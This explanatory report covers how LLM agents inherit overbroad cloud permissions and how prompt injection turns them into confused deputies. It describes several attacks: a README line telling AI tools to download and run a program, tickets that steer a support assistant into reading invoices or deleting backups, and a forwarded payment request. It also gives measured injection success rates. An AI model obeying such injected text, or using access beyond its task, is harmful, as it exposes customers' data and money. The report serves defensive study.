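# How LLM Components Inherit and Amplify Cloud Misconfigurations

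## What are cloud roles, storage settings and LLM pipelines, and how do they meet?

A cloud misconfiguration is a setting in a cloud account that allows more access or exposure than its owner needs or intends, such as a storage area that anyone on the internet can read, or permission to delete records given to a program that only displays them. Companies now connect large language models (LLMs) to the same accounts, where the models search stored documents, answer customers, run code and change infrastructure. A model uses permissions that someone set up in the account, so if those permissions allow too much access, the model has that access too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure use different names for the parts involved, but the ideas are much the same.

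### How a cloud account decides who may do what

Cloud platforms handle actions such as reading a file, starting a server or deleting a database as requests, and identity and access management (IAM) checks each request before the platform carries it out. According to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, administrators control access by writing policies that define which identities can perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. Users and roles start with no permissions, so an identity other than the account's root user can do only what a policy allows.

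Administrators can attach a policy to an identity ("this program may read these files") or to a resource ("these accounts may read this storage area"). Either way, each statement in the policy has an effect (allow or deny) and a list of actions.

A role is an identity that belongs to no particular person and has no password or permanent key. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that whoever assumes a role receives temporary credentials for that session, and that a trust policy on the role determines who may assume it. Programs often use roles. AWS's Lambda service, for example, runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand. Each function has an execution role, which Lambda assumes automatically whenever someone calls the function, according to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*. The caller needs permission only to call the function, but the code runs with the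 role's permissions, which may be far wider than the caller's own.

Google Cloud uses service accounts for the same purpose. Some are service agents, which Google creates and manages so that its services can act in a customer's project. In *Double Agent*, a study from the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) point out that service agents often automatically receive broad permissions across the whole project.

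Policies most easily become too broad through wildcards, which are asterisks that match many actions or resources at once. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) distinguishes wildcards by how much they match. A prefix wildcard might match every database action whose name begins with "Get". A service wildcard such as s3:* grants all 106 actions of S3, Amazon's storage service, and a bare asterisk grants every action on every service. Wildcards work the same way for resources, so a policy can cover one folder, all storage or everything in the account.

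The opposite ideal is least privilege, which means granting an identity only the permissions its task needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined an application that fell short of this without using any wildcard. Five functions managed a list of tasks in one database table, and all five shared a policy with six permissions, though each needed only one. The function that listed the tasks could therefore also delete them. Sharing one policy was less work than writing five, and such shortcuts are common.

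A program on a cloud server gets its temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that only software on that machine can reach. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that developers no longer have to copy secret keys into their programs, because the machine supplies fresh credentials for its own role. But an attacker may trick a web application on the machine into fetching the address and passing on the reply, which is called server-side request forgery. AWS therefore introduced a second version of the service, which requires a program to open a session and obtain a secret token before it can request anything else. Most tricked applications cannot do this, but code already running on the machine can, because it can open a session the same way legitimate software does.

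### What makes a storage bucket public or writable

S3 stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, so a bucket is public only if someone made it public. The owner can do this either with a bucket policy that grants everyone access or with the older access control lists, which grant rights to predefined groups such as "everyone".

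Read and write access to a bucket are granted separately, and the difference matters for everything that later relies on the bucket. Public read access exposes the contents. AWS warns that public write access on an access control list lets anyone upload, overwrite or delete objects. It can also be hard to tell whether a policy is public. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* treats a policy as public unless it restricts access to fixed values, such as a named account or network. One of its examples lets anyone add files if the request comes from a private network, but the network's identifier contains a wildcard, so any private network qualifies and the policy is public.

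AWS introduced a safeguard called Block Public Access in 2018. Two of its four settings block new public grants, and the other two override existing ones. Since April 2023 AWS has switched it on for every new bucket, though an owner with the right permission can still switch it off.

Block Public Access restricts access by outsiders but doesn't change the policies attached to roles inside the account, which AWS advises customers to inspect separately. A bucket can therefore be closed to the internet but open to every function whose role has a storage wildcard. The wildcard `s3:*` also includes permission to rewrite a bucket's policy and remove its public access block.

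### The parts of an LLM pipeline and the role behind each

An LLM pipeline is a chain of cloud components in which a language model reads data and its output leads to answers or actions. An agent is a pipeline in which the model chooses and calls tools over several steps. AWS's main service for agents is Bedrock AgentCore, introduced in 2025. AWS's older service, Bedrock Agents, no longer takes new customers, but *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works* still clearly explains the loop that agents run.

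The service sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. The model predicts which tool to call or which document store to search, and with what parameters. The service makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer. The developer's instructions, the user's messages and the retrieved results are therefore all part of the same text.

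The model has no role of its own. It takes in text and returns text, and the program around it needs permission to call it. In AgentCore, that program runs under an execution role. The sample policy in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lets this role write logs and performance traces and call any available general model in any region. AWS's *Security and access controls*, which covers its harness (a ready-made version of the agent loop), recommends narrowing such resource lists for production.

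Some instructions are kept in storage outside the program. The harness can fetch "skills", which are bundles of written guidance and scripts, from an S3 bucket or a code repository each time it runs. It treats whatever it fetches as trusted and does not check it.

Tools are functions or APIs that an agent may call. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025), AgentCore's Gateway component converts existing APIs and services into compatible tools "with minimal code". AWS says the gateway's service role needs permission to invoke a Lambda function used as a tool. Tools that rely on this role share it, and AWS calls its permissions "the upper bound" for what any authorized caller can exercise through the gateway. For a Lambda function, that bound covers only the call. Once the function starts, it runs under its own execution role, so a gateway with tightly limited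 permissions can still invoke a function that may do almost anything.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the pipeline searches a store of documents, called a knowledge base, for text relevant to a question. The knowledge base reads its source files under its own service role. AWS's *Create a service role for managed Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* gives a sample policy that lets this role list and read one named bucket and do nothing else in storage. The agent's role needs only permission to query the knowledge base, so the person asking the question needs no access to the bucket. Unless the developer adds a check, a search can return documents that this person could not open directly.

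Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps or conversations. In the harness, the execution role can create, read and delete memory entries. Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, gives agents similar but broader access through a service agent that it attaches by default. Shparaga and Hasson found that this service agent can read all chat sessions and stored memories, and can also list and read the files in the project's storage buckets.

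A code interpreter is a tool that lets an agent run code written by the model. AgentCore runs this code in a small isolated machine. If the customer assigns the machine an execution role, it has a metadata service too. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the machine can get the role's credentials from that service. The isolation keeps the code away from other customers' machines, while the role determines what the code can do in the account. AgentCore's browser tool, which lets an agent visit websites, works the same way.

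Finally, the agent's execution role writes logs and traces. In Bedrock Agents, a full trace includes the prompt at every step, the model's output, and the responses from tools and knowledge bases. The trace is useful for finding errors but is also a second copy of whatever data the agent handled.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An LLM receives instructions and data as one text, so it can mistake one for the other. In direct prompt injection, a user types input that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in data that the model reads later, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that a user asks to set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description file that tells AI systems to download and run a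 program. The assistant reads the file, treats the line as an instruction and runs the program. The user, who asked for nothing harmful, may never see the line.

Filters and clearer separation between instructions and content help, but Dehghantanha does not consider them reliable and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. AWS's harness checks the structure of a request but not the meaning of the prompt, so it leaves customers to guard against malicious instructions.

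An injected instruction does damage through the agent's permissions. Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

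Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to specify which it meant to use for a particular file. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when the operators widened the compiler's permissions. Hardy thought checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. Users could then give the compiler only the access they already had.

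A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege induces to misuse its authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, applies the idea to AI agents. The fit is close because an agent acts under its own role, on behalf of a user, after reading text that may come from neither of them. AWS recommends in its guidance on credentials that an execution role have no more privileges than the people who can invoke it, which is a partial remedy in the same spirit as Hardy's. Tools could also act with each user's own permissions, but the harness supports this only for callers who sign in with a token from an identity provider. It does not pass the individual user's identity to the tools when callers use AWS's own request signatures.

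### A support assistant

A fictional online shop sells kitchen appliances and uses an LLM assistant to answer customers' questions. Each question arrives through a web form and becomes a ticket. The assistant reads the ticket, searches the shop's manuals and return rules, and calls a function that saves and fetches attachments, such as photographs of a broken mixer. The developer wrote the function so that other teams could use it too. It takes a storage operation, a bucket name and a file name, all filled in by the model, and passes them to S3. During testing, the developer gave the function's role permission to perform every storage action on every bucket, and nobody narrowed the role afterwards. AWS's Lambda guide describes this habit and tells developers to reduce the permissions before release.

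| Part | Role | What the role allows | Data, and who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (model, instructions, loop) | The agent's execution role | Call the model, read tickets, query the knowledge base, call the function, write logs | Tickets, from any customer |
| Knowledge base | Its own service role | List and read the documents bucket | Manuals and return rules, from shop staff |
| Attachment function | The function's execution role | Every storage action on every bucket | Attachments, from any customer; in practice any file in the account's storage |
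| Logs | The agent's execution role | Add entries | Ticket text and tool results, from the agent |

The account has four buckets, for documents, attachments, invoices and database backups, all with Block Public Access on. A customer has no identity in the account and cannot open any of the buckets, but the customer's words enter the prompt from which the model chooses an operation, a bucket and a file name. For the work the shop had in mind, the function's role would need permission only to read and write objects in the attachments bucket.

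## How does an LLM component inherit the weaknesses of the cloud account it runs in?

An LLM component inherits a weakness when it runs under an identity that has more access than the task needs, or when it calls a tool that does. The shop's attachment function could open every bucket in the account before the assistant first called it, and its role would have been just as broad if the developer had connected it to an ordinary web form. The excess access can come from several sources, and the person who chose the permissions often did not build the agent.

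### Roles that developers attach to agents and tools

As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains, an agent gets its authority either from a user who delegates it or from its own managed identity. On AWS, the managed identity is the execution role.

An ordinary program makes roughly the same requests every day, so a careful developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's requests depend on what someone asks of it and can change partway through a task. A single fixed role has to cover every task the agent supports, so it will often be too broad for the current one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that because agents are valuable for their flexibility, developers are tempted to give them a wide range of tools and credentials from the start.

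Even a well-written role gives only coarse control over access. The shop could limit its function to the attachments bucket, but the function would still use the same role for every customer, so the role would not stop it from fetching one customer's photographs while answering another.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists common mistakes such as giving an agent's role every storage action for convenience, and widening the role whenever the agent gets an access error without asking whether it should have made the request. The second mistake is easy to make because a model may attempt something the task didn't call for, and the refusal then looks like a missing permission.

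Copying an official example can have a similar effect. One of the sample execution roles AWS publishes for AgentCore lets an agent download container images (packaged programs) from every repository the account has in that region, although the agent needs only its own.

### Default roles that set-up tools create

Many developers never choose a role because a setup tool creates one for them. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the AgentCore starter toolkit generates an execution role if the developer doesn't name an existing one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the permissions of these generated roles covered the whole account. AWS told the group that the roles "should never be used in a production system", and it now recommends a newer tool for new projects.

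Broad default permissions predate agents. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined the default roles of several AWS services, including SageMaker, where customers build and run machine learning models, and Glue, which processes data. Some of these roles had full access to S3. SageMaker's quick set-up created a role that could read and write objects in any bucket.

Aqua Security tested how this affects someone who loads a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model there can include a script, which SageMaker runs when it loads the model. The user only imported a model, but the researchers' script ran under the default role and altered files in the buckets where Glue keeps its job scripts. It could do this because the role covered buckets unrelated to SageMaker.

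AWS narrowed these defaults after the report, but roles created earlier keep their permissions until their owners edit them, so AWS also emailed affected customers to tell them to narrow their existing roles. Aqua Security also found a default role with full S3 access in the source code of Ray, a popular open-source framework for running machine learning on many computers. The project had not replied to Aqua by the time Aqua published its findings.

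In August 2026, AWS (2026) released role manager, a feature that creates default roles as customers set up services in its web console, or reuses an existing role whose permissions match. It is on by default for accounts created through AWS's new sign-up process. AWS argues that setting up roles for common patterns is repetitive work that people need not do by hand. That is reasonable, and a well-made template may well be safer than a policy written in a hurry, but the feature also means more customers will run agents under roles they have never read. Where it is on, AgentCore already attaches such a role unless the developer picks another. AWS has a separate guide to narrowing roles afterwards.

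### Managed services built on older services

Cloud providers often build a new service on top of an existing one, and the new service inherits the old one's settings. The security company Tenable calls this the Jenga concept, and its *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* describes it as a pattern in which risky defaults pass from one layer to the next.

Google's Vertex AI Workbench, for example, provides notebooks, which are web pages where data scientists write and run code. Each notebook runs on a Compute Engine virtual machine, which by default uses the Compute Engine default service account as its identity. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*, Google automatically grants default service accounts the Editor role on the project unless an administrator has set a policy that prevents it. An Editor can change most things in a project. With these defaults,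 someone who creates a notebook to try out a model gets a machine that can alter the project's databases and storage. Any code that runs in the notebook, including code that a model wrote, has the same access.

The layers can also be invisible to the customer. Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) describes a flaw in Cloud Composer, a Google service that schedules data pipelines. When a user added a software package, Composer automatically started a job in Cloud Build, which builds software. The job ran under Cloud Build's default account, which had broad permissions. The package's installation script ran inside the job and could get the account's credentials from the metadata service. A user with permission only to edit a Composer environment could use those credentials to gain control of far more of the project. Google fixed the flaw by having Composer install packages under the environment's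 own account.

A year earlier, Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* had described the same pattern in Cloud Functions, Google's counterpart to Lambda, where deploying a function also started a build behind the scenes. Neither case involved a language model, but both matter for agents because developers use functions like these as tools, and someone who reviews only the function's own role would miss the account that built it.

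Shparaga and Hasson documented that Vertex AI's service agent has broad access to chat sessions and storage. The agent is also a risky default, but it came with the AI service itself.

### Policies that several functions share

When functions share a policy, each one gets the permissions that all the others need, as in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's task list application. These excess permissions build up in two larger applications in the same study.

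A photo-management application had 18 functions under one policy, which included seven face-recognition actions that none of the code used. The developers had presumably planned a feature or removed one. In a restaurant ordering application, the shared policy gave all 11 functions full control of the service that AWS customers use to release new versions of their software. A function that takes orders does not need that access, which accounts for 517 of the application's 570 permissions. If the restaurant offered its menu search to an agent as a tool, the search function would still run with permission to change software releases, however tightly the developer limited the agent's own role.

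### A person's credentials lent to an agent

An agent can also act under a person's identity. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop often uses the cloud login the developer is already using, and companies are making this kind of access easier. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* describes an integration with the password manager 1Password that lets Anthropic's Claude log in as if it were a human user.

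Whether this is safe depends mostly on whose credentials the component uses. If the shop's assistant had only the rights of the customer it was serving, it could not open the invoices, and the arrangement would be close to what Hardy proposed. An administrator has broad access because the job involves many different tasks, and an agent with the administrator's login gets all of that access even if its task is to rename a file.

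The platform may also let a program claim to act for a person. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes permission to issue access tokens for any user ID the caller supplies, without checking with an identity provider that the user has signed in. AWS's sample execution role includes the same permission for the agent's own identity. For production, AWS advises customers whose applications receive signed user tokens to deny this method and allow only the one that verifies those tokens.

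### How much surplus access serverless code has

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions in 789 AWS Lambda applications with 1,293 functions. Their tool, PrivLess, estimates from the source code which permissions each function needs. It follows the code from the function's entry point through everything it calls and collects each request to an AWS service. Where it can, it traces variables back to their values to find which bucket or table a request concerns. It then looks up the permissions each request requires in a table built from official documentation.

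PrivLess compares the permissions it infers with the policy the developer wrote and discards any that the developer never granted. It also keeps some granted permissions for which it found no request, because code analysis can miss requests. It keeps such a permission only if the function demonstrably uses the service it belongs to, the permission fits how the function uses that service (a function that only reads gets no write permission), and PrivLess has not already traced the permission to a different function.

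With wildcards expanded into individual actions, the applications had been granted 538,390 permissions, of which their code needed 1,896. On average, each application was granted about 680 permissions and needed 2.4. The July 2026 version of the study reported averages of 418.75 and 1.55, and a revision raised both. Neither pair of averages describes a typical application well, because the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions held about 98% of all the permissions. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The tool classified 47.7% of applications as having more permissions than they needed.

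| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Estimated possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all functions | 699 | 738.89 | 73.97% |
| A separate policy for each function | 52 | 23.23 | 41.35% |
| Both kinds of policy | 19 | 1,089.47 | 88.20% |
| Wildcards in actions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.69% |
| No wildcards in actions | 605 | 14.72 | 61.78% |

Applications with separate policies had far fewer permissions, though still many more than they needed. The comparison is imperfect because only 52 applications used separate policies, and their developers may be more careful in other ways. The dataset also has only about 1.6 functions per application, so many of the 699 "shared" policies probably served a single function. The 19 applications with both kinds did worst, perhaps because permissions add up, and a narrow policy for one function does little if a broad shared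 policy also applies to it.

Some of the surplus permissions were dangerous. In 41.3% of the applications, the policies allowed functions to delete data or the storage that held it. Twelve applications could switch off logging or delete alarms, and none of them needed to.

The PrivLess paper reports tests of the reduced policies on five applications. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and on AWS itself 21 of 31 did. The paper attributes only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed, because the code reached AWS through another company's library. PrivLess cannot detect requests made that way, so it will sometimes call a necessary permission excessive. The applications also came from public code repositories, which contain tutorials and starter templates as well as real products (one of the five test applications was a starter template).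 Companies' private code may be better or worse.

These were serverless applications in general, not specifically functions that agents call. The results matter for agents because their tools are often Lambda functions, which keep their own roles when an agent calls them. The harm that surplus permissions can do depends on the function's code. A function that can only list tasks will not delete them, even if its role allows it, unless an attacker finds a way to run other code inside it. The shop's attachment function lets the model choose the operation, the bucket and the file, so only the role limits what the model can do with it.

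### What security companies find in their customers' accounts

Most figures on companies' live accounts come from firms that sell products to find or fix the problems they count. Tenable, Intruder and Datadog collect data from organisations that use their tools, and these organisations are not a random sample of cloud users. Each firm also decides for itself what counts as excessive.

The most reliable figures concern defaults, because it takes little judgement to check whether a default is still in place. For its 2025 report, Tenable analysed production workloads on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud over two years. Of the organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, 77% had at least one notebook running under the overprivileged default Compute Engine account. Only a fifth of Google Cloud users had set up Workbench, so this finding applies to roughly 15% of Google Cloud users (Tenable, 2025).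 Among organisations with SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook with root access, which is enabled by default and gives full control of the machine.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found a similar pattern on Azure, where organisations also appear to keep default settings. Microsoft's AI resources come with long-lived access keys already generated, and 97% of the Azure organisations had left this default unchanged.

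Tenable (2026) reports that in 2026, 18% of organisations had roles with "critical or high excessive permissions" that AWS's AI services could assume. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 13% had roles with critical excessive permissions and that 70% of the roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. An inactive role remains available to an attacker who gets into the account. The report does not give the number of organisations examined.

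Another Tenable figure is hard to use because it has been reported in two ways. According to Tenable's own article, 52% of non-human identities, such as roles and service accounts, had critical excessive permissions. Information Security Buzz quoted a Tenable manager as saying that 52% of organisations had such identities, which is a much weaker claim.

Excess permissions are common well beyond AI services. The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026), produced for Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, covers 3,000 organisations over the 12 months to July 2026. In 83% of AWS accounts, at least one policy allowed an identity to gain further permissions, and 53% of Google Cloud accounts had an overly permissive service account. Weak identity controls affected 97% of AWS accounts, 90% of Azure accounts and 87% of Google Cloud accounts, but that category also includes lapses such as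 missing multi-factor login.

Weak identity controls became more common as organisations grew, affecting 87% of the smallest and 98% of the largest, while most other kinds of misconfiguration in Andrew's data became rarer. Andrew attributes this to larger organisations having more people, and therefore more roles and more complexity. Part of the increase may also be because an organisation with thousands of roles is more likely to have at least one misconfigured role.

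*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a more extreme figure from a vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Counting unused permissions can overstate how many are unneeded, because a permission for a yearly backup goes unused for most of the year.

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on a 1Password survey of 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, conducted from 26 May to 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 46% of the developers were running agents in production. Of all respondents, 71% said agents could reach sensitive data, and 41% reported that agents had access to data nobody had approved for them. Among developers,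 40% gave agents access that continued after the task was finished. 1Password also reports that 53% of technical employees gave agents overly permissive access.

These answers are estimates that respondents often could not check, as 71% also said their company could not fully see which agents were using credentials. In the same survey, 27% reported a security incident or breach from an overprivileged non-human identity, rising to 33% among developers who use agents. But the question covered every service account and API key, so the results do not show how many of those incidents involved an agent.

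## Why is the same misconfiguration more dangerous when a model can act on it?

An excessive permission does no harm until someone uses it. To do that in an ordinary application, an outsider usually has to steal the role's credentials or run code inside a program that holds them. If a language model chooses what the program does, the outsider may only need to write something the model will read, so far more people can use the same permission.

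### The support assistant before and after the model

Suppose the shop had first connected its attachment function to an ordinary upload page. When a customer picks a photograph, the page's code always calls the function with the same operation (save) and the same bucket (attachments). Nothing the customer types affects which bucket the function opens, however broad the function's role is. To read an invoice, an outsider would have to find a flaw in the page or the function, tamper with a software library the function loads, or steal a login that is allowed to call the function directly. These attacks all happen, but they take skill or luck.

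The shop then replaces the page with the assistant. Now the model chooses the operation, bucket and file name after reading the customer's ticket. S3 checks only whether the function's role allows the request, which it does. The file's contents go back into the prompt, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

A customer can therefore write a ticket that requests a file from the invoices bucket and presents this as a normal step in a return. If the model complies, the customer gets someone else's invoice. The customer doesn't need to know the buckets' names, because the role has permission to list them. A customer could also ask the assistant to delete the backups. Nobody has changed the role since the upload page was in use.

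*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formalizes this with a set R of permitted pairs, each pairing a user or agent with a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). The shop's customer and the invoices fit this condition, as does the paper's own example, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

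The formal condition misses cases in which the user does have access. Suppose the shop's manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's tickets, and one of them contains an instruction to send the invoices to an outside address. The manager is allowed to open the invoices, so the condition isn't met, but the outsider who wrote the ticket has still misused the agent's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a looser description that covers users with and without access: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

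### Who can attack, and with what skill

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assumes an attacker who can't change the agent's software, tools or policies, and can only write text that reaches the model, such as an email, a support ticket, a web page or a product description.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built agents that could run commands on a computer and tried to get 18 models to unpack and start a hidden malicious program. Seventeen models did so when the request came directly in the prompt, and 15 did when it came from a document planted in the agent's knowledge base. All 18 did when another agent passed the request on, including models that had refused it from the other two sources. The same wording worked across models, and Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that such attacks need minimal technical expertise.

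Those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker therefore can't rely on injected text to get into an account, but loses very little when an attempt fails.

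### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n attempts fail. A customer can easily open 20 tickets. With p = 0.05 and n = 20, the term is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

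Independence is a strong assumption that often fails in published measurements. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a benchmark that measures how often an attacker gets through within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that model, and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) give later ones.

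| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September test) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and by a wide margin after 100 attempts. One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against half of an attacker's targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is 5%, but after 20 attempts per target, the attacker succeeds against only 44% of targets on average. The Fable 5.1 card shows this kind of variation in coding tasks. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts. If every scenario had been equally easy,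 the attacker would have succeeded in practically all 40, but it failed in nine.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests, because p rises as they learn. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and this version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Screening tool results for injected instructions reduced these rates to 12.80% and 18.21%. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. For example, twenty strange tickets from one new customer would stand out if someone were reviewing them.

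Attackers can also send one text to many targets. Anthropic describes an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and works on every agent that follows them. The average number of successes is 1,000 times the success rate per attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. Even a model that falls for 0.1% of attempts, Fable 5.1's rate on the benchmark, would let about one attack through on average.

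The rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers include. In July, attackers got through to Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, they got through 4.8% of the time on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Models keep improving, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But the shop can't know p for its own assistant, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that raises it.

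### Permitted steps that add up to harm

IAM checks each request separately, so it can determine whether a role may read a file and whether a role may send a message, but not whether the message contains the file. In an ordinary program, the developer writes the order of these steps and can review it, but an agent chooses the order while it runs, so text in the prompt can lead it to perform a sequence that nobody planned.

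The shop's assistant has to read files and reply to customers. Neither ability is alarming alone, but together they make it possible to leak an invoice. Anthropic makes the same point about any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls the effect "authority amplification via tools". When someone manipulates a model that has tools, it takes a wrong action instead of just writing a wrong answer, and broad or long-lived permissions make the possible actions worse.

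The steps may also be spread over several agents. In a scenario from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid payment credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot determine that the instruction came from an email or that the user asked only for a summary.

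*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness from the attacker's side. Agents often accept instructions or summaries from other agents without checking the authority behind them, so an attacker who takes over a low-privilege agent can forge a message that a more privileged one will act on. Lupinacci and colleagues found that models ran commands for other agents after refusing them from other sources, which suggests the risk is more than theoretical, at least for models of that period.

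Ordinary software flaws can also become links in such chains. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack that altered a knowledge database so that an agent sent sensitive user data to a malicious application. The database flaw let the attacker control text that the agent read, and the agent's tools let it send the data. A company that fixes flaws in order of severity could easily leave this one until last, since on its own it would only produce bad search results.

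### No person in between, and little trace

Before the assistant was deployed, a customer who wanted someone else's invoice would have had to ask an employee. Fraudsters sometimes talk employees into such things, but an employee who refused a strange request in the morning would probably be suspicious of a similar one in the afternoon and might mention it to a colleague. The assistant handles each ticket as a new conversation unless the developer connects them, and it answers in seconds at any hour.

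Companies can require a person to approve every action a model takes with its tools, but that removes much of the benefit of having an agent, so some are automating the approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now defaults to "auto mode", which screens incoming text for injected instructions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In Anthropic's browser tests, which covered 110 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Running an agent without human approval is therefore most dangerous when no automated check replaces it, as in the shop.

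An attack through the agent is also harder to recognise afterwards. If the shop logs access to its buckets, the entry for the stolen invoice shows the attachment function's role reading a file it is allowed to read. A thief with stolen credentials often connects from an unfamiliar place, which security teams look for, but a misled agent's request comes from the usual place through the usual function.

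The evidence does exist in the shop's case, because the agent's own log holds the ticket and the tool results. An investigator who suspected something could match the times of the two records. *Delegation Without Trust* goes further and calls for every step in a chain of agents to be cryptographically traceable to permission that a human gave. Dehghantanha also asks whether investigators can trust the logs, since attackers may try to hide what they did. The shop's agent can only add log entries, but if the shop archives its logs in a bucket, the attachment function's role can delete them.

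### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

When a developer gives a model a refund tool, the model can request refunds. Someone or something must still decide, for each call, whether the model may refund that amount to that account for that customer. Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of available tools "capability gating" and the decision about a particular call "per-call authorization".

Developers can easily mistake validating a tool call for authorizing it, because tools come with a schema, a description of the values they accept. The framework that runs the agent may check that the amount is a number and the destination is an account. A refund to the attacker's account passes both checks. In the shop, a schema could at least list the attachments bucket as the only allowed value, which would keep the model away from the invoices. But like a narrower role, it couldn't stop one customer from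 getting another's photographs.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined whether widely used software makes this second decision by default. The audit covered two open-source frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code, looking for a mandatory check that would compare the values in each call with a policy before the call ran, and block the call if the result was unclear. None of the three had one by default.

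LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, typically check the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can add a step where a person approves the call. LlamaIndex also runs any tool whose name exists, and if the name doesn't exist, it reports this to the model without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit limits which kinds of action are available, and developers can restrict its Stripe key further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

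Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the change went through on a simulated payment system. LlamaIndex did the same, but ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the call.

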